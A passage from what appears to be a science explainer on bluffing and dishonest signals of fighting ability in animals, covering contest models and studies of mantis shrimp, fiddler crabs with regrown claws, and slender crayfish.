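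In this case bluffing has spread until the weakest residents gain very little by it, averaging 0.287 if they threaten and 0.284 if they stay silent. With a difference this small, details that the model leaves out could matter a good deal. For instance, the model's residents have to fight when an intruder attacks, whereas soft mantis shrimp usually run. Being able to run would make bluffing more attractive.

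Even if such a balance exists, evolution might never reach it. Researchers have argued about this for a related model with cost-free signals, and Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, found that the outcome depended mostly on the assumed costs and the population's starting strategies. Noble simulated the evolution of several kinds of signaling and concluded that reliable communication evolved in "a surprisingly narrow range of circumstances".

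### Why it matters who pays

The pattern depends on a penalty that falls only on residents that threaten and then lose. If the penalty fell on every resident that threatened, regardless of the outcome, no equilibrium could exist in which only some residents threaten and their threats deter intruders.

The earlier table shows why. With no penalty for threatening, a threat would improve the weak resident's average by 4.2, the middling one's by 0.9 and the strong one's by 0.6. If every resident incurs the same penalty and it is below 0.6, all of them threaten, and the display no longer distinguishes one from another. If the penalty is slightly higher, the strong residents stop first. Above 0.9 the middling ones stop too, and only weak residents still threaten. A threat then reveals weakness, so intruders attack more readily when they see one, and weak residents have no reason to keep threatening.

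The same thing happens if every resident that an intruder attacks suffers the penalty, including those that win. Strong residents have the least to gain from avoiding a fight, so they are the first for which displaying is not worthwhile. *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (Hurd 1997) similarly concluded, using a different model, that if costs are what make signals of strength honest, those signals must be less costly for strong animals.

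This complicates the standard explanation of honest displays, which Leimar and McNamara summarize as saying that signaling strength would be too costly, or impossible, for weak animals. In the 1995 model, the cost deters middling animals from displaying but not the weakest ones. The timing of the cost matters as well as its size. An animal uses energy on a display whether or not its opponent leaves, so a display whose only cost was energy would not produce this pattern unless it tired strong animals less.

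Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons proposed testing whether animals that threaten and lose suffer more than animals that lose without threatening. If they don't, the model's explanation fails for that species. The lower injury rate among soft mantis shrimp that threatened doesn't answer this question, because it includes contests that ended after a threat, before either animal struck. The test has to compare only residents that an intruder attacked and beat.

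The model would also lose support if middling residents threatened as often as the strongest and weakest. Steger and Caldwell compared soft animals with hard ones, so they could show that the weakest threaten often, but not that middling animals threaten less. To test that, a researcher would need to rank the hard-shelled residents by strength and see whether the strongest of them give most of the displays.

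The model also assumes that neither animal knows the other's strength, because an opponent can't see whether a mantis shrimp has recently molted. But mantis shrimp can judge size, and residents that are soft from molting take it into account when they bluff. A more realistic model would let both animals see each other's size and keep only the molt hidden. The trade-off would probably remain, since a soft resident would still have no other defense, but it would mainly threaten intruders small enough to be worth bluffing.

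### When every male exaggerates

Noble objected that models of aggressive signaling rarely allow more than two steps, an exchange of signals and then a choice of actions. Real contests often give animals another chance to back out. The model by Dashtbali and colleagues adds that chance by including a stage of light contact between display and fighting. It also differs in the kind of bluff it covers, because every male has a signal, such as a crest or a weapon, whose size evolves, while a weak animal in the mantis shrimp models either threatens or doesn't.

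Two males compete for a mating worth 0.7. After displaying, each decides whether to go on or yield. If only one goes on, he gets the mating. If both yield, they share it. If both go on, they make contact, each loses 0.3, and they face the same decision again. If neither yields this time, they fight. The winner gains 0.7 and the other male loses 1.

Let B be a male's body size and S the size of his signal. At the display stage, his opponent sees only a combination of the two, his perceived fighting ability:

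perceived fighting ability = (1 + S)B.

Dashtbali and colleagues compared dishonest and honest signals, both of which make a male's fighting ability look like (1 + S)B. A dishonest signal, such as raised fur, doesn't help him fight, so his actual ability is just B. An honest signal, such as a weapon, helps him fight as much as it appears to, so his actual ability is also (1 + S)B.

If two males have a body size of 1.5 and only one has a signal, of size 1, his perceived fighting ability is 3, twice his rival's. With the model's default settings and no general bias toward going on or yielding, this lowers the rival's chance of going on to contact from 50% to 41%. At the contact stage, males respond to actual ability instead. A dishonest signal then has no effect, and the rival goes on to fight half the time, as he would against an equal. If the signal is honest, the rival goes on to fight only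 a third of the time, and the male with the signal wins two out of three fights.

The signal and the body each have a size that would be best if there were no contests, and the penalty for departing from it rises with the square of the difference. Dashtbali and colleagues started from a uniform population and followed the small changes that selection favored in body size, signal size and willingness to continue at each stage, until no small change brought an advantage. They reached the same result from every starting point.

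Honest signals consistently ended up larger than dishonest ones because they both deter rivals and help win fights. This result depends on the assumption that both kinds of signal require equal resources. Raised fur probably takes fewer resources to grow than antlers do, and Dashtbali and colleagues acknowledge that animals able to choose between the two might invest more in the one that requires less.

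Aggressiveness, meaning how readily males go on to the next stage, barely differed between honest and misleading signals. It depended mainly on the value of the mating and the costs of contact and losing, which don't change with the honesty of the signal. If the stakes are the same, a population of males with misleading crests should therefore fight about as readily as one with real weapons.

Dishonest signals keep working in this model for a different reason than in the other two. An opponent can't separate the signal from a male's actual size, so ignoring the exaggeration would mean ignoring real differences in size as well. Body size varies by up to 40% either side of the average, and signal size by only 10%. If the average signal has a size of 1, the factor (1 + S) ranges only from 1.9 to 2.1, so every male looks about twice as formidable as he is, and the one that looks more formidable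 is usually the stronger. The exaggeration largely cancels out, as it does with the lowered larynx of a roaring stag, but a male without it would look weak beside his rivals.

Dashtbali and colleagues see a parallel in the courtship of a dance fly, *Rhamphomyia longicauda*. Males bring females prey and prefer large females, which tend to be more fertile. Females have evolved inflatable abdominal pouches that make them look larger. The pouches exploit a preference that would otherwise be useful to males, who can't drop it without losing information about fertility.

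### The cost of losing and the size of the bluff

The model also predicts that dishonest signals grow as fights become more dangerous. When losing does little harm compared with the value of the mating, two males that make contact each take a penalty of 0.3 and always go on to fight. As losing becomes more harmful, fewer males are willing to make contact, so more contests end at the display stage, the only stage at which a dishonest signal is useful.

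Once losing is harmful enough, males in contact start to back down. Contact then becomes a comparatively safe way to find out how strong a rival is, so males are more willing to try it even though fights are more dangerous. Fewer contests end at the display stage, and dishonest signals shrink again. The chance that a contest ends in a fight falls throughout as losing becomes more harmful. Honest signals first shrink and then grow, the opposite of dishonest signals, because they also matter during contact and fights.

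Dashtbali and colleagues suggest testing the prediction that males invest most in dishonest signals where displays settle most contests. Comparing related species could do this, as long as their signals took similar resources to grow. If useless ornaments were largest in species whose contests usually go on to contact, the model would be wrong about what makes the ornaments worth having. Researchers could also test whether opponents really can't separate the ornament from the body by enlarging some males' ornaments without changing their body size. If rivals treated these males no differently, the model would not apply to that species.

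The model can't show how unreliable a display can become before receivers stop responding to it. Males can evolve to be bolder or more cautious, but the model fixes how strongly they respond to perceived differences in fighting ability, so they can't evolve to ignore the display. Dashtbali and colleagues expect that receivers might ignore a signal if it became extremely unreliable, though even a weak link with fighting ability may be enough to keep them responding when they have no better information. Blanchard's cricket frogs, for example, judge rivals by the frequency of their calls, which is only weakly related to fighting ability.

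## Fiddler crabs with regrown claws

Fiddler crabs live in crowded colonies on tidal mudflats. A male has a small claw for feeding and a huge one that can make up 40% of his weight. He waves the large claw to attract females and fights with it, and rivals use its length to judge how strong he is. If he loses it, he grows another of about the same length but with a weaker grip. In several species, the new claw never grips as strongly as the original.

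A mantis shrimp is soft for no more than ten days after a molt, so its bluff is brief. A crab with a permanently weak claw overstates his strength in every contest for the rest of his life, and in some populations more than 40% of males have regrown claws. Researchers call them regenerated males, and call those that still have their first large claw original males. (Older papers put all these species in the genus *Uca*, which taxonomists have since split. *Uca annulipes*, *U. mjoebergi* and *U. lactea* are now in *Austruca*, *U. pugilator* and *U. uruguayensis* in *Leptuca*, and *U. vomeris* in *Gelasimus*.)

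### Losing and regrowing a claw

A male may break off his own claw during an attack by a predator, an escalated fight or a difficult molt. Losing it may save his life. *Fiddler crab claws work as a deflection antipredator defence* (2025) found that the claw's color attracts predators' attention and so reduces fatal attacks on the body.

A replacement claw takes several molts to reach full size. Ribeiro, Farías and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of the post-autotomy regeneration of a sexual trait*, induced captive *L. uruguayensis* to shed their claws and found that the new claw was still small after one molt. Males on a mudflat recovered the full length in about five months. Wakabayashi and Muramatsu report in *Weak males do not work hard* that this takes about four months in *A. lactea*. Males seem to avoid fighting until the claw has regrown. Muramatsu and Koga (2016), in *Fighting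 with an unreliable weapon*, watched 138 *A. lactea* fights and saw none involving a claw that was clearly still growing.

A full-length regrown claw has a different shape from an original one. In *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*, Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2008) measured 57 regrown and 124 original claws of *A. mjoebergi* near Darwin, Australia. For their length, the regrown claws weighed less and had a longer, thinner movable finger and a smaller palm. Many also lacked teeth along the inner edge, and researchers recognize regrown claws by this absence. The palm contains the muscle that closes the claw, so a smaller palm means a weaker pinch.

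In *A. annulipes* the regrown claw keeps this slender form however many times the crab molts. In other species, regrown claws can be harder to identify. Ribeiro and colleagues measured 259 large claws of *L. uruguayensis* and could separate newly regrown claws from full-sized ones, but the full-sized ones ranged continuously from robust to slender. Nobody can count the bluffers exactly in such a species, so most of the evidence comes from species in which original and regrown claws look distinct to people.

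### How a fight escalates

Males fight mainly over burrows. A burrow protects a crab from predators and gives it water, and the crab feeds around it. Females also mate and incubate their eggs in a male's burrow. Males without a burrow wander through the colony and try to take one from a resident.

A contest usually starts with the two males lining up their claws, which lets them compare lengths. Muramatsu and Koga divide what follows into three stages:

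1. **Contact.** The claws touch, and the males may shove each other. There is little or no risk of injury.
2. **Interlock.** The claws cross and at least one male pinches the other's claw. They push hard, often with a squeaking noise, and either could get hurt.
3. **Fling.** One male lifts the other off the ground or flips him over. The risk of injury is high, and so is the risk of losing the burrow.

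Of the 110 fights with a clear winner that Muramatsu and Koga analyzed, 58 ended early, at the contact stage. Opponents in these fights differed more in size than opponents that went on to interlock claws, as expected if early contact helps a smaller male recognize that he is outmatched.

A male with a regrown claw is at no disadvantage while he and a rival compare claw lengths, because the rival cannot see that the claw has less muscle inside its shell. The weakness matters once they lock claws. He should therefore do well in contests that end before that point and badly in longer ones.

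### Rivals do not seem to notice

In 2000, Patricia Backwell and colleagues described this pattern in *A. annulipes* in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*. Males with regrown claws were worse fighters, but their claws still deterred males with original claws from starting fights. The regenerated males were also at no disadvantage in mating. Regrown claws are common in this species, occurring in 16% to 44% of males.

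Reaney, Backwell and colleagues then studied *A. mjoebergi*, in which regrown claws are much rarer. Of the 269 males in their sample plots, 20 (7.4%) had regrown claws. To find out whether wandering males target weak residents, they watched marked burrows for 30 minutes each. Wanderers challenged 28 of 77 residents with regrown claws (36%) and 27 of 86 with original claws (31%).

If wanderers could recognize a regrown claw, they should have preferred to challenge its owner. They showed no clear preference, but the samples are fairly small. The data are compatible with wanderers challenging residents with regrown claws anywhere from 10 percentage points less often to 20 points more often than residents with original claws. A strong preference for challenging weak residents is therefore unlikely, but a mild one is possible.

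Residents with regrown claws nevertheless lost their burrows sooner. Reaney and colleagues watched 27 pairs of similar-sized males, one with a regrown claw and one with his original claw, and checked every hour until a new male had replaced one of them. The male with the regrown claw was replaced first in 20 of the 27 pairs. Since wandering males challenged both kinds of resident about equally often, those with regrown claws probably lost more of their fights.

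Males with regrown claws also avoided fights when they needed a new burrow. Reaney and colleagues took 44 matched pairs of original and regenerated males from their burrows and released them elsewhere in the colony. Thirty of the original males got a new burrow by evicting a resident male, but only 18 of the regenerated males did. The other 26 regenerated males evicted a female or found an empty burrow. This didn't take them significantly longer or make them walk further, though it may have left them with worse burrows.

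Females looking for a mate approached 11 of 77 males with regrown claws and only 3 of 86 with original claws, so the regrown claw did not put them off from a distance. But a female inspects a male's burrow before she mates, and none of the 33 males that mated had a regrown claw. Reaney and colleagues infer that females rejected males with regrown claws because of the quality of their burrows, although they did not compare the burrows.

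The mating result is also weaker than it looks. Regenerated males made up 7.4% of the population, so they would normally account for only two or three of 33 matings, and chance alone would produce none about 8% of the time. Reaney and colleagues' approximate test put the probability at 3%, and an exact calculation would also give a figure below 8% if females chose only among large males, more of whom have regrown claws. Ribeiro and colleagues cite several studies that found no such disadvantage, including a 2016 paper by Clark and Backwell subtitled *a lesson in sample sizes*. In Ribeiro and colleagues' own data on *L. uruguayensis*, males that mated in crowded patches had more robust claws than expected for their size, while those in sparse patches did not.

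### Choosing an opponent

Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, tested the Darwin crabs by having 48 males with original claws and 38 with regenerated claws pinch a force sensor. Original claws closed harder, both overall and for their size.

The second test measured how well a male can hold on inside a burrow. Lailvaux and colleagues glued a thread to each crab's shell, let him walk into a mesh-lined tube and pulled until he came out. Males with regrown claws held on about as well as males with original claws, even after the researchers allowed for claw size. So a regrown claw exaggerates the strength of a male's grip, but there is little sign that it exaggerates how hard he is to drag out.

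Lailvaux and colleagues nevertheless describe the regrown claw as a dishonest signal of both kinds of strength. Among males with original claws, those with longer claws for their body size had more of both kinds, but among males with regrown claws, neither relationship was statistically significant. A significant slope in one group and a nonsignificant slope in the other do not show that the slopes differ. For closing force, the slopes were 0.064 for original claws and 0.041 for regrown ones, a difference of 0.023 with a standard error of about 0.035, which could easily be due to chance.

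Before any adjustment for body size, regenerated males with longer claws had a stronger grip and were harder to pull out. A rival that judges these males by claw length will overestimate the grip of most of them, but will still tend to rank them in the right order.

Lailvaux and colleagues also recorded fights between residents and wanderers:

| Resident | Wanderer | Fights the resident won |
|---|---|---|
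| **Original** | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| **Original** | Regenerated | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| **Regenerated** | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Residents usually win, but those with regrown claws won clearly less often than those with original claws. Wanderers with regrown claws showed no such disadvantage. Against residents with original claws, wanderers with regrown claws won 14% of their fights and wanderers with original claws won 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

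Lailvaux and colleagues favor the explanation that a wanderer, unlike a resident, can choose his opponent. When Jennions and Backwell (1996) released 82 male *A. annulipes* into a colony, the males tended to approach burrow owners slightly smaller than themselves. A wanderer with a regrown claw can do the same, which helps make up for his weak grip. If the owner doesn't give way, the wanderer can try another burrow.

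A resident with a regrown claw can't choose his challengers. His claw may deter males with smaller claws, but he had the best chance of beating those males anyway. The males that do challenge him are likely to have claws at least as large as his, and most have the muscle expected for a claw of that size. A soft, newly molted mantis shrimp has a little more control, because it can threaten a small intruder and run from a large one. The crab's claw is always visible, and the wandering male decides whether to start the fight.

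Lailvaux and colleagues add that a regenerated wanderer may be bigger than he seems. In their population, body size accounted for over 95% of the variation in original claw length but less than 70% for regrown claws, which tended to be relatively short on large males. A regenerated male that picks an opponent with a similar claw will therefore often be the larger animal. This can't be the whole explanation in every species, since Muramatsu and Koga found that regrown claws in *A. lactea* were, on average, about as long for the body as original ones.

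Large *A. annulipes* males sometimes choose to help smaller neighbors drive off an intruder, typically one that is smaller than the helper but larger than the neighbor. Callander, Jennions and colleagues (2011) reported in *Even Weak Males Help Their Neighbours* that males with regrown claws do this too. They can presumably do so because the intruders they take on are smaller than they are.

A weak regenerated claw lowers a male's fighting ability but does not necessarily make him quicker to give up, and he may be able to compensate by fighting harder when he is defending his own burrow. In *A. annulipes*, regenerated males are more likely than others to lose their burrows outside the mating period, but not during it. A burrow is worth more during the mating period because it can also bring a male matings, which should increase his resolve.

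### Persisting against a larger claw

A rival who can't see which claws are weak can still fight a male with a large claw instead of backing down. Muramatsu and Koga looked for this behavior in the 138 fights they recorded on a mudflat in Wakayama, Japan, in 2011. Of the 139 males involved, 29 had regrown claws.

Males with regenerated claws won 15 of their 36 decided fights against males with original claws, or 41.7%, partly because their claws were on average 1.5 mm longer. Muramatsu and Koga estimated that a regenerated male would beat an original male with a claw of equal length 29% of the time, and would need a claw 2.1 mm longer to have an even chance.

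A regenerated male's chance of winning depends heavily on which opponent he chooses. By the same estimates, he has about a 59% chance if his claw is 3 mm longer than his opponent's, but only about a 10% chance if it is 3 mm shorter. Typical claws in this population are around 20 mm long, so neither mismatch is extreme.

Regenerated males also seemed to prefer fights in which their grip mattered less. The large claw can be on either side of the body, and two claws lock together more tightly when both are on the same side. Opponents were same-handed in 63% of fights between two original males, but in only 40% of fights involving at least one regenerated male. Chance would have produced about half. Muramatsu and Koga suggest that original males seek out same-handed opponents and regenerated males avoid them. If original males can't recognize a regrown claw, their preference should be the same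 whatever the opponent, so the lower figure would have to come from the regenerated males.

Males with regrown claws tended to give up once the claws locked. Of the 73 fights between males with original claws, 17 reached the fling stage, compared with only 2 of the 36 in which one male had a regrown claw. The overall difference in how far fights escalated fell just short of statistical significance. In one fight, an intruder pinched a resident's regrown claw, which was 4.5 mm longer than the intruder's. The resident tried to shake himself free and then gave up his burrow.

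A male with his original claw can therefore beat an opponent that looks stronger if he persists. The male with the regrown claw had the longer claw in 22 of the mixed fights, and the male with the original claw still won 9 of them (41%). When both males had original claws, the one with the shorter claw won about 22% of the time. The 42.9% in Muramatsu and Koga's abstract is a different figure, the share of original-clawed males' wins that came against longer regrown claws. In the most lopsided case, a male with a 17 mm original claw defeated one with a regrown claw of nearly 25 mm, who fled just before they interlocked claws.

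Muramatsu and Koga call this persistence a "counter-bluff" tactic. A male can use it without detecting bluffs, by treating any large claw as possibly weak and persisting long enough for a weak opponent to give up. The tactic also makes contests harder for males with large original claws, who have to push back opponents that would otherwise have left.

Persisting makes sense if early contact is safe. By the simple sum for cheap tests, a test is worthwhile when its cost is less than the proportion of bluffs times the value of the prize. About a fifth of the males in Wakayama had regrown claws, so pushing a large opponent would be worthwhile if it cost less than about a fifth of what the burrow was worth. Near Darwin, where 7.4% of males were regenerated, it would have to cost less than about a fourteenth. (This assumes that a push always exposes a regrown claw and wins the burrow, which is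 too generous.)

If males persist because bluffing is common, those in Wakayama should persist more than those near Darwin when burrows and dangers are similar. Without such a comparison, it isn't clear that persistence evolved in response to bluffing. A male that ignores his opponent's size and fights until he reaches his own limit would also beat some opponents with larger claws. Muramatsu and Koga acknowledge that this kind of fighting could produce some of the patterns they saw.

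### Why the claw is weak, and what that saves

In *Building a dishonest signal*, Bywater, Seebacher and Wilson (2015) investigated why regrown claws are weaker in *G. vomeris* from Queensland. They compared 75 males with original claws to 29 with regenerated claws. For a given size, regrown claws had less muscle. Their longer, thinner fingers also gave the muscle less leverage, which weakened the grip at the tip.

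Regrown claws were weaker even with the same amount of muscle. Bywater and colleagues suspected that their muscle might have less capacity to produce energy, so they measured three enzymes involved in energy production in a separate group of 23 males. They found no difference between the two kinds of claw. Poorer leverage may account for some of the remaining weakness. The arrangement of the muscle fibers and their nerve supply may also contribute, but the researchers did not examine either.

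Muscle uses energy even when a crab is resting, so a claw with less muscle uses less energy. Bywater, White and Wilson (2014), in *Metabolic incentives for dishonest signals of strength in crustaceans*, found that original claws of *G. vomeris* used 43% more oxygen than regrown ones. According to the same team's conference abstract, *It's costly to be honest*, claw muscle accounts for 12% of resting energy use in a male with a regrown claw, about half the figure for a male with his original claw. Wilson Performance Lab's *Why be fake* (2012) gives about 22% for males with original claws, so a male with a regrown claw saves around a tenth of his resting energy.

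Bywater and colleagues suggest that this energy saving could be an incentive for dishonesty. It also shows a weakness in the idea that signals must be reliable if they take a lot of energy. Rivals respond to the length of the claw, but much of the energy goes to the muscle, which they can't see. A male can therefore have a long claw without all the muscle it normally indicates.

Even a long claw with little muscle takes energy to carry, however. Allen and Levinton (2007) found that male sand fiddler crabs (*L. pugilator*) with their large claw intact used more energy for their weight and had less endurance on a treadmill. Saving on muscle is also an incentive only if the crab could have grown a stronger claw, and the measurements of oxygen use don't show that it could.

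### Why regrown claws are so common

Bywater and colleagues report that 10% to 45% of the males in a population have regrown claws, though the figure near Darwin is lower, at 7.4%. In the models of mantis shrimp, how often weak animals bluff depends on how well bluffing works. In fiddler crabs, the share of males with regrown claws depends first on how often males lose their claws and how long they live afterward, and bluffing affects that share only if it changes one of these.

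Even at a modest yearly rate of loss, regrown claws become more common as males age if the original form never returns. If 10% of males with original claws lost them each year, and regenerated males survived as well as the others, then 27% of the survivors from a group that all began with original claws would have regrown ones after three years. The Darwin data fit this pattern, since 3.9% of small males had regrown claws, compared with 10.7% of large males, which are generally older.

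Differences between populations could therefore reflect differences in danger. Ribeiro and colleagues found that *L. uruguayensis* males in crowded patches had smaller palms for the length of their claws. They suggest two reasons. Shorebirds hunt more in crowded patches, so more males may lose claws there, and males that fight more may have less energy for building muscle. (Crowding may also change what happens to bluffers, a possibility that Bywater and Wilson (2012), in *Is honesty the best policy*, tested.)

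Reaney and colleagues propose that how readily males shed their original claw may depend on how much a regrown one would disadvantage them. Regenerated *A. mjoebergi* males near Darwin seemed to have more trouble mating than regenerated *A. annulipes* males, so selection may have made *A. mjoebergi* males more reluctant to give up a claw. That would explain why few of them have regrown claws, but the explanation depends on the uncertain mating result. Researchers could test it directly by seizing males of both species by the claw and timing how soon they shed it.

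Rivals probably keep paying attention to claw length, even though many claws are weak, because it remains a useful guide to who will win. In Wakayama, where about a fifth of males had regenerated claws, the male with the longer claw still won 81 of 108 fights. A male that ignored claw length there would get into fights with many large males that have their original claws. A large male with a regenerated claw can also beat a smaller male with an original one. In a population where 45% of males had regenerated claws, length would be a less accurate guide, but rivals could still do better by using it than by ignoring it.

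### A bluff, or the best the crab can do?

A regrown claw is a bluff in that it makes the male's grip look stronger than it is. It is less clear whether natural selection favored a long, weak claw because it deceives rivals. Reaney and colleagues say regenerated males are probably making the "best of a bad job", because they can't grow an exact copy of the lost claw.

A crab seems to lack the energy to replace everything at once. In one laboratory experiment, 36 sand fiddler crabs regrew their claws while 37 others kept theirs. Over four molts, the regenerating males gained more claw length but less body width and weight than the others. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a crab must divide limited energy at each molt between the length of the claw and the muscle in it. A small male has many molts ahead in which to improve his claw, but a large male has fewer, and a short claw would probably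 get him no mates however strong it was.

Favoring length when regrowing a claw would be worthwhile even if it fooled no rivals, because females also respond to length. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* notes that a claw that makes a good signal is large and light, whereas one that makes a good weapon is short and heavy. Across species, claws that were long for their weight tended to produce less force. A regrown claw looks like a compromise that favors signaling. Bywater and colleagues suspect that female choice has shaped regrown claws in *G. vomeris*, in which case their effect on rivals could be a by-product.

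The evidence from courtship is mixed. In 2023, Wakabayashi and Muramatsu filmed 111 *A. lactea* males with original claws and 107 with regenerated claws. The regenerated males waved less in July and August, when original males waved most. This is odd if the long claw is mainly for attracting females. The regenerated males may have been saving energy for growth, or mating on the surface at females' burrows, where waving matters little. Reaney and colleagues found no difference in waving in *A. mjoebergi*.

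Males with regrown claws tend to choose smaller opponents, avoid fights that would test their grip, and give up when the claws lock. This behavior is better evidence of bluffing than the claw itself. A male could learn it by losing fights, or he could respond directly to how weak his claw is. Either way, he gets some of the benefit of a large claw while limiting the harm when an opponent tests it.

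Poor fighters may be more likely to lose claws in the first place, which could skew every comparison of fighting success between males that had lost a claw and males that hadn't. Lailvaux and colleagues recommend following the same males through the loss and regrowth of a claw. If researchers chose at random which males shed their claws, they could separate the effect of the new claw from any earlier weakness. Feeding some of those males more than others would also help show why the claw is weak. If well-fed males grew much more muscle, a shortage of energy would be the likely cause, but if they had energy to spare and still didn't fill the claw with muscle, the case that selection favors a bluff that saves energy would be stronger.

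## Crayfish and snapping shrimp whose claws mislead rivals

A male fiddler crab has a weak claw because he lost his first one. In the slender crayfish, *Cherax dispar*, weak claws are common even in males not known to have lost any. The species lives in creeks and swamps on the sand islands off southeast Queensland, and both sexes carry two large front claws of similar size. As in fiddler crabs, the shell hides the muscle, and male claws of the same size can differ tenfold in how hard they pinch. (Some of the weak ones may be regrown. Graham (2021), in *Honest and Dishonest Communication in Crayfish*, found that regrown claws of a North American species, the virile crayfish, pinch 40% less hard than originals, but nobody has shown that regrowth explains the weak claws of slender crayfish.)

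Two males start a contest cautiously, by whipping each other with their antennae. If they are similar in size, they then take turns tapping each other's claws. Usually only males close in size go on to grapple.

Wilson, Angilletta and colleagues (2007), in *Dishonest Signals of Strength in Male Slender Crayfish (Cherax dispar)*, ran a tournament among 32 males to test whether claw size or claw strength better predicted success. They measured each male's claws from photographs and had him pinch metal plates connected to a force sensor. They then paired the males for ten minutes at a time. A male got two points for winning a fight and one for chasing off an opponent without a fight. In the first round, each male faced the other three members of a randomly drawn group of four. Two further rounds separated the winners from the losers, with extra points for reaching the higher groups.

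Wilson and colleagues compared five path models, which are sets of linked equations describing how traits affect one another. In the best-fitting model, body length affected a male's rank only indirectly, while claw size and claw strength could each affect it directly. This model had 91% of the statistical support, though that figure only compares it with the other four. Males with larger claws ranked higher, and claw strength had no detectable effect. Wilson and colleagues found the same result using only one first-round bout per male, so it doesn't depend on how they scored the later rounds.

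Strength did matter when similar-sized males fought. In ten such fights, the winners had clearly stronger claws than the losers.

### How rank can follow size when fights follow strength

These two results are compatible because few contests become fights. In Live Science's *Crayfish Fake Out Attackers With Large, Weak Claws*, Angilletta says that most conflicts end without fighting, usually because the smaller male backs away quickly.

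Suppose that 80 of every 100 contests end at the display stage, and the male with the larger claw wins them. The other 20 become fights, and the male that is stronger for his claw size wins those. If strength for claw size is unrelated to which male has the larger claw, the larger-clawed male wins all 80 displays and half of the fights, or 90% of contests. The male that is stronger for his size wins half of the displays and all 20 fights, or 60%. Strength therefore has only a small effect on overall success, even though it decides every fight, and the effect could easily go undetected in a tournament of 32 males.

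A male with large, weak claws is therefore at risk only against a male whose claws are about as large. If he loses a claw in such a fight, it can take two years to grow back, and he doesn't get to mate while it is small, according to ASU Now's *Animals can also lie to themselves?* (2019).

Angilletta and Wilson measured both claws of male slender crayfish in a 2012 study, whose abstract appears in Yirka (2012), *Research duo finds crayfish use deception to ward off other males*. The two claws often differed in strength, and this difference was only weakly related to any difference in size. Testing one claw may therefore not expose a bluff, because an opponent that has felt a weak pinch from one claw can't assume the other is weak too. The differences in strength persisted when the researchers measured the animals again under other environmental conditions, which suggests that the weak pinches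 came from weak claws rather than from less effort.

### Are females more honest?

Female slender crayfish seem to fit the standard theory better. A conference abstract by the same research group, *Honest and dishonest signals of strength in Australian slender crayfish (Cherax dispar)*, reports that females' larger claws tended to be stronger, and that females with stronger claws tended to win.

Female claw muscle is also stronger for its size. Wilson and colleagues removed claws from eight males and eight females and electrically stimulated the closing muscle. Male muscle produced about 237 kilonewtons per square meter of cross-section, and female muscle about 460. They suggest that males put resources into claw size rather than muscle quality.

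In a later study of the same population, claw size predicted strength slightly better in males than in females, so the contrast between honest females and dishonest males is too simple. *Costs and benefits of increased weapon size differ* measured 97 males and 60 females. Males pinched with an average force of 18.2 newtons and females with only 3.2, so male claws are much stronger despite their poorer muscle. Claw size accounted for 54% of the variation in strength among males and 42% among females. If size and strength both follow a bell curve, the animal with the larger claws is also the stronger in about 76% of random pairs of males and 72% of random pairs of females.

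By this measure, male claws are at least as informative as female claws, partly because they vary much more in size. But a rough calculation from the reported averages and standard errors suggests that a male's strength typically differs from what his claw size predicts by about 60% of the average male's pinch strength, compared with about a third for females. Two males with equally large claws may therefore differ greatly in strength, and such males are the most likely to fight.

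One reason for the difference, Wilson and colleagues suggest, is that males often lose claws in fights and may do better to regrow the shell quickly and fill in the muscle later. But it does not appear in every crayfish species. Among virile crayfish, claw size is a poor guide to strength in both sexes. Benson and Clotfelter, in *Size, but not sex, predicts pinch force and exoskeleton mechanical properties*, found that males of that species and a close relative pinch harder than females only because their claws are larger.

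In the yabby (*Cherax destructor*), an Australian relative of the slender crayfish, claw size is again a loose guide to strength in both sexes, but here it is the females whose rank follows claw size alone. Males fight more, and both claw size and strength affect their rank. Graham notes that males escalate often enough that a large, weak claw might not deter opponents. Whether claw size alone determines rank may depend more on how often contests escalate to fighting than on the animal's sex.

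Large claws also slow male slender crayfish. A crayfish touched on the claws escapes by flicking its tail and shooting backward. Males reached 107 cm per second on average and females 142. The correlation between speed and claw size relative to body length was −0.57 in males and −0.26 in females. Only the male correlation was statistically significant, but the samples are too small to show that the sexes differ. *Costs and benefits of increased weapon size differ* proposes that this loss of speed acts as a handicap, which would keep large claws reliable as a signal of quality.

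As with other displays that handicap the animal, the loss of speed would deter bluffing only if it harmed strong males less than weak ones. The study found no link between speed and claw strength, so the loss may limit how large claws grow without stopping weak males from growing large ones.

### Do weak males know that they are weak?

A male that knew his claws were weak could use them to threaten and then leave before a fight. Angilletta, Kubitz and Wilson asked whether slender crayfish do this. Their paper, *Self-deception in nonhuman animals* (2019), used game theory to predict how males should behave with and without knowledge of their own strength.

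A male might pinch with only 5 newtons even though the average for claws of that size is 20. If he knows his own strength, he should rarely escalate against a male with equally large claws, because he can expect that opponent to pinch with 20 newtons. If he knows only the size of his claws, the contest looks even to him, and he should escalate as readily as a strong male would.

Angilletta and colleagues tested these predictions by staging contests between 20 males and a pool of 77 opponents, after measuring the size and strength of their claws. Whether a male escalated depended mainly on whose claws were larger. Males that were weak for their claw size escalated somewhat less often than others, but far more often than they should have if they had known their strength.

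The experiment shows that weak males mostly behave as if they were strong. Angilletta and colleagues describe this as meeting a condition required for self-deception, and ASU Now goes further, reporting that crayfish "buy into their own bluff". But weak males would behave the same way if they simply didn't know how strong they were. To deceive itself, an animal would presumably need information about its strength that it then fails to use.

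Crayfish might know how strong their own claws are, since they use them to catch prey and drive off predators. But a male can know that his claw crushes snails without knowing that it is weaker than other males' claws. He might learn that only by fighting, and most contests end before he can.

Some aspects of a crayfish's condition do affect its behavior. *Effects of Cheliped Amputation on the Personality of Crayfish* found that crayfish with more intact claws were more aggressive, but a missing claw is much easier to notice than a weak muscle, and the injury itself might make an animal timid. Even a crayfish's sense of its own size may be indirect. *Shelter size influences self-assessment of size in crayfish, Orconectes rusticus* describes keeping similar-sized crayfish in small, medium and large shelters to alter how large they judged themselves to be.

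Acting strong may benefit a weak male whether or not he knows he is weak. If he hesitated whenever an opponent stood its ground, opponents could easily expose him. Angilletta argues that selection should favor the extra aggression if its benefits outweigh the long-term harm from fights the male should have avoided. Fiddler crabs with regrown claws seem to behave differently, since they tend to give up once the claws lock. Researchers could investigate further by weakening a strong crayfish's claws without changing how they look, letting him use them for some weeks, and seeing whether he becomes more cautious.

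### Snapping shrimp and signal residuals

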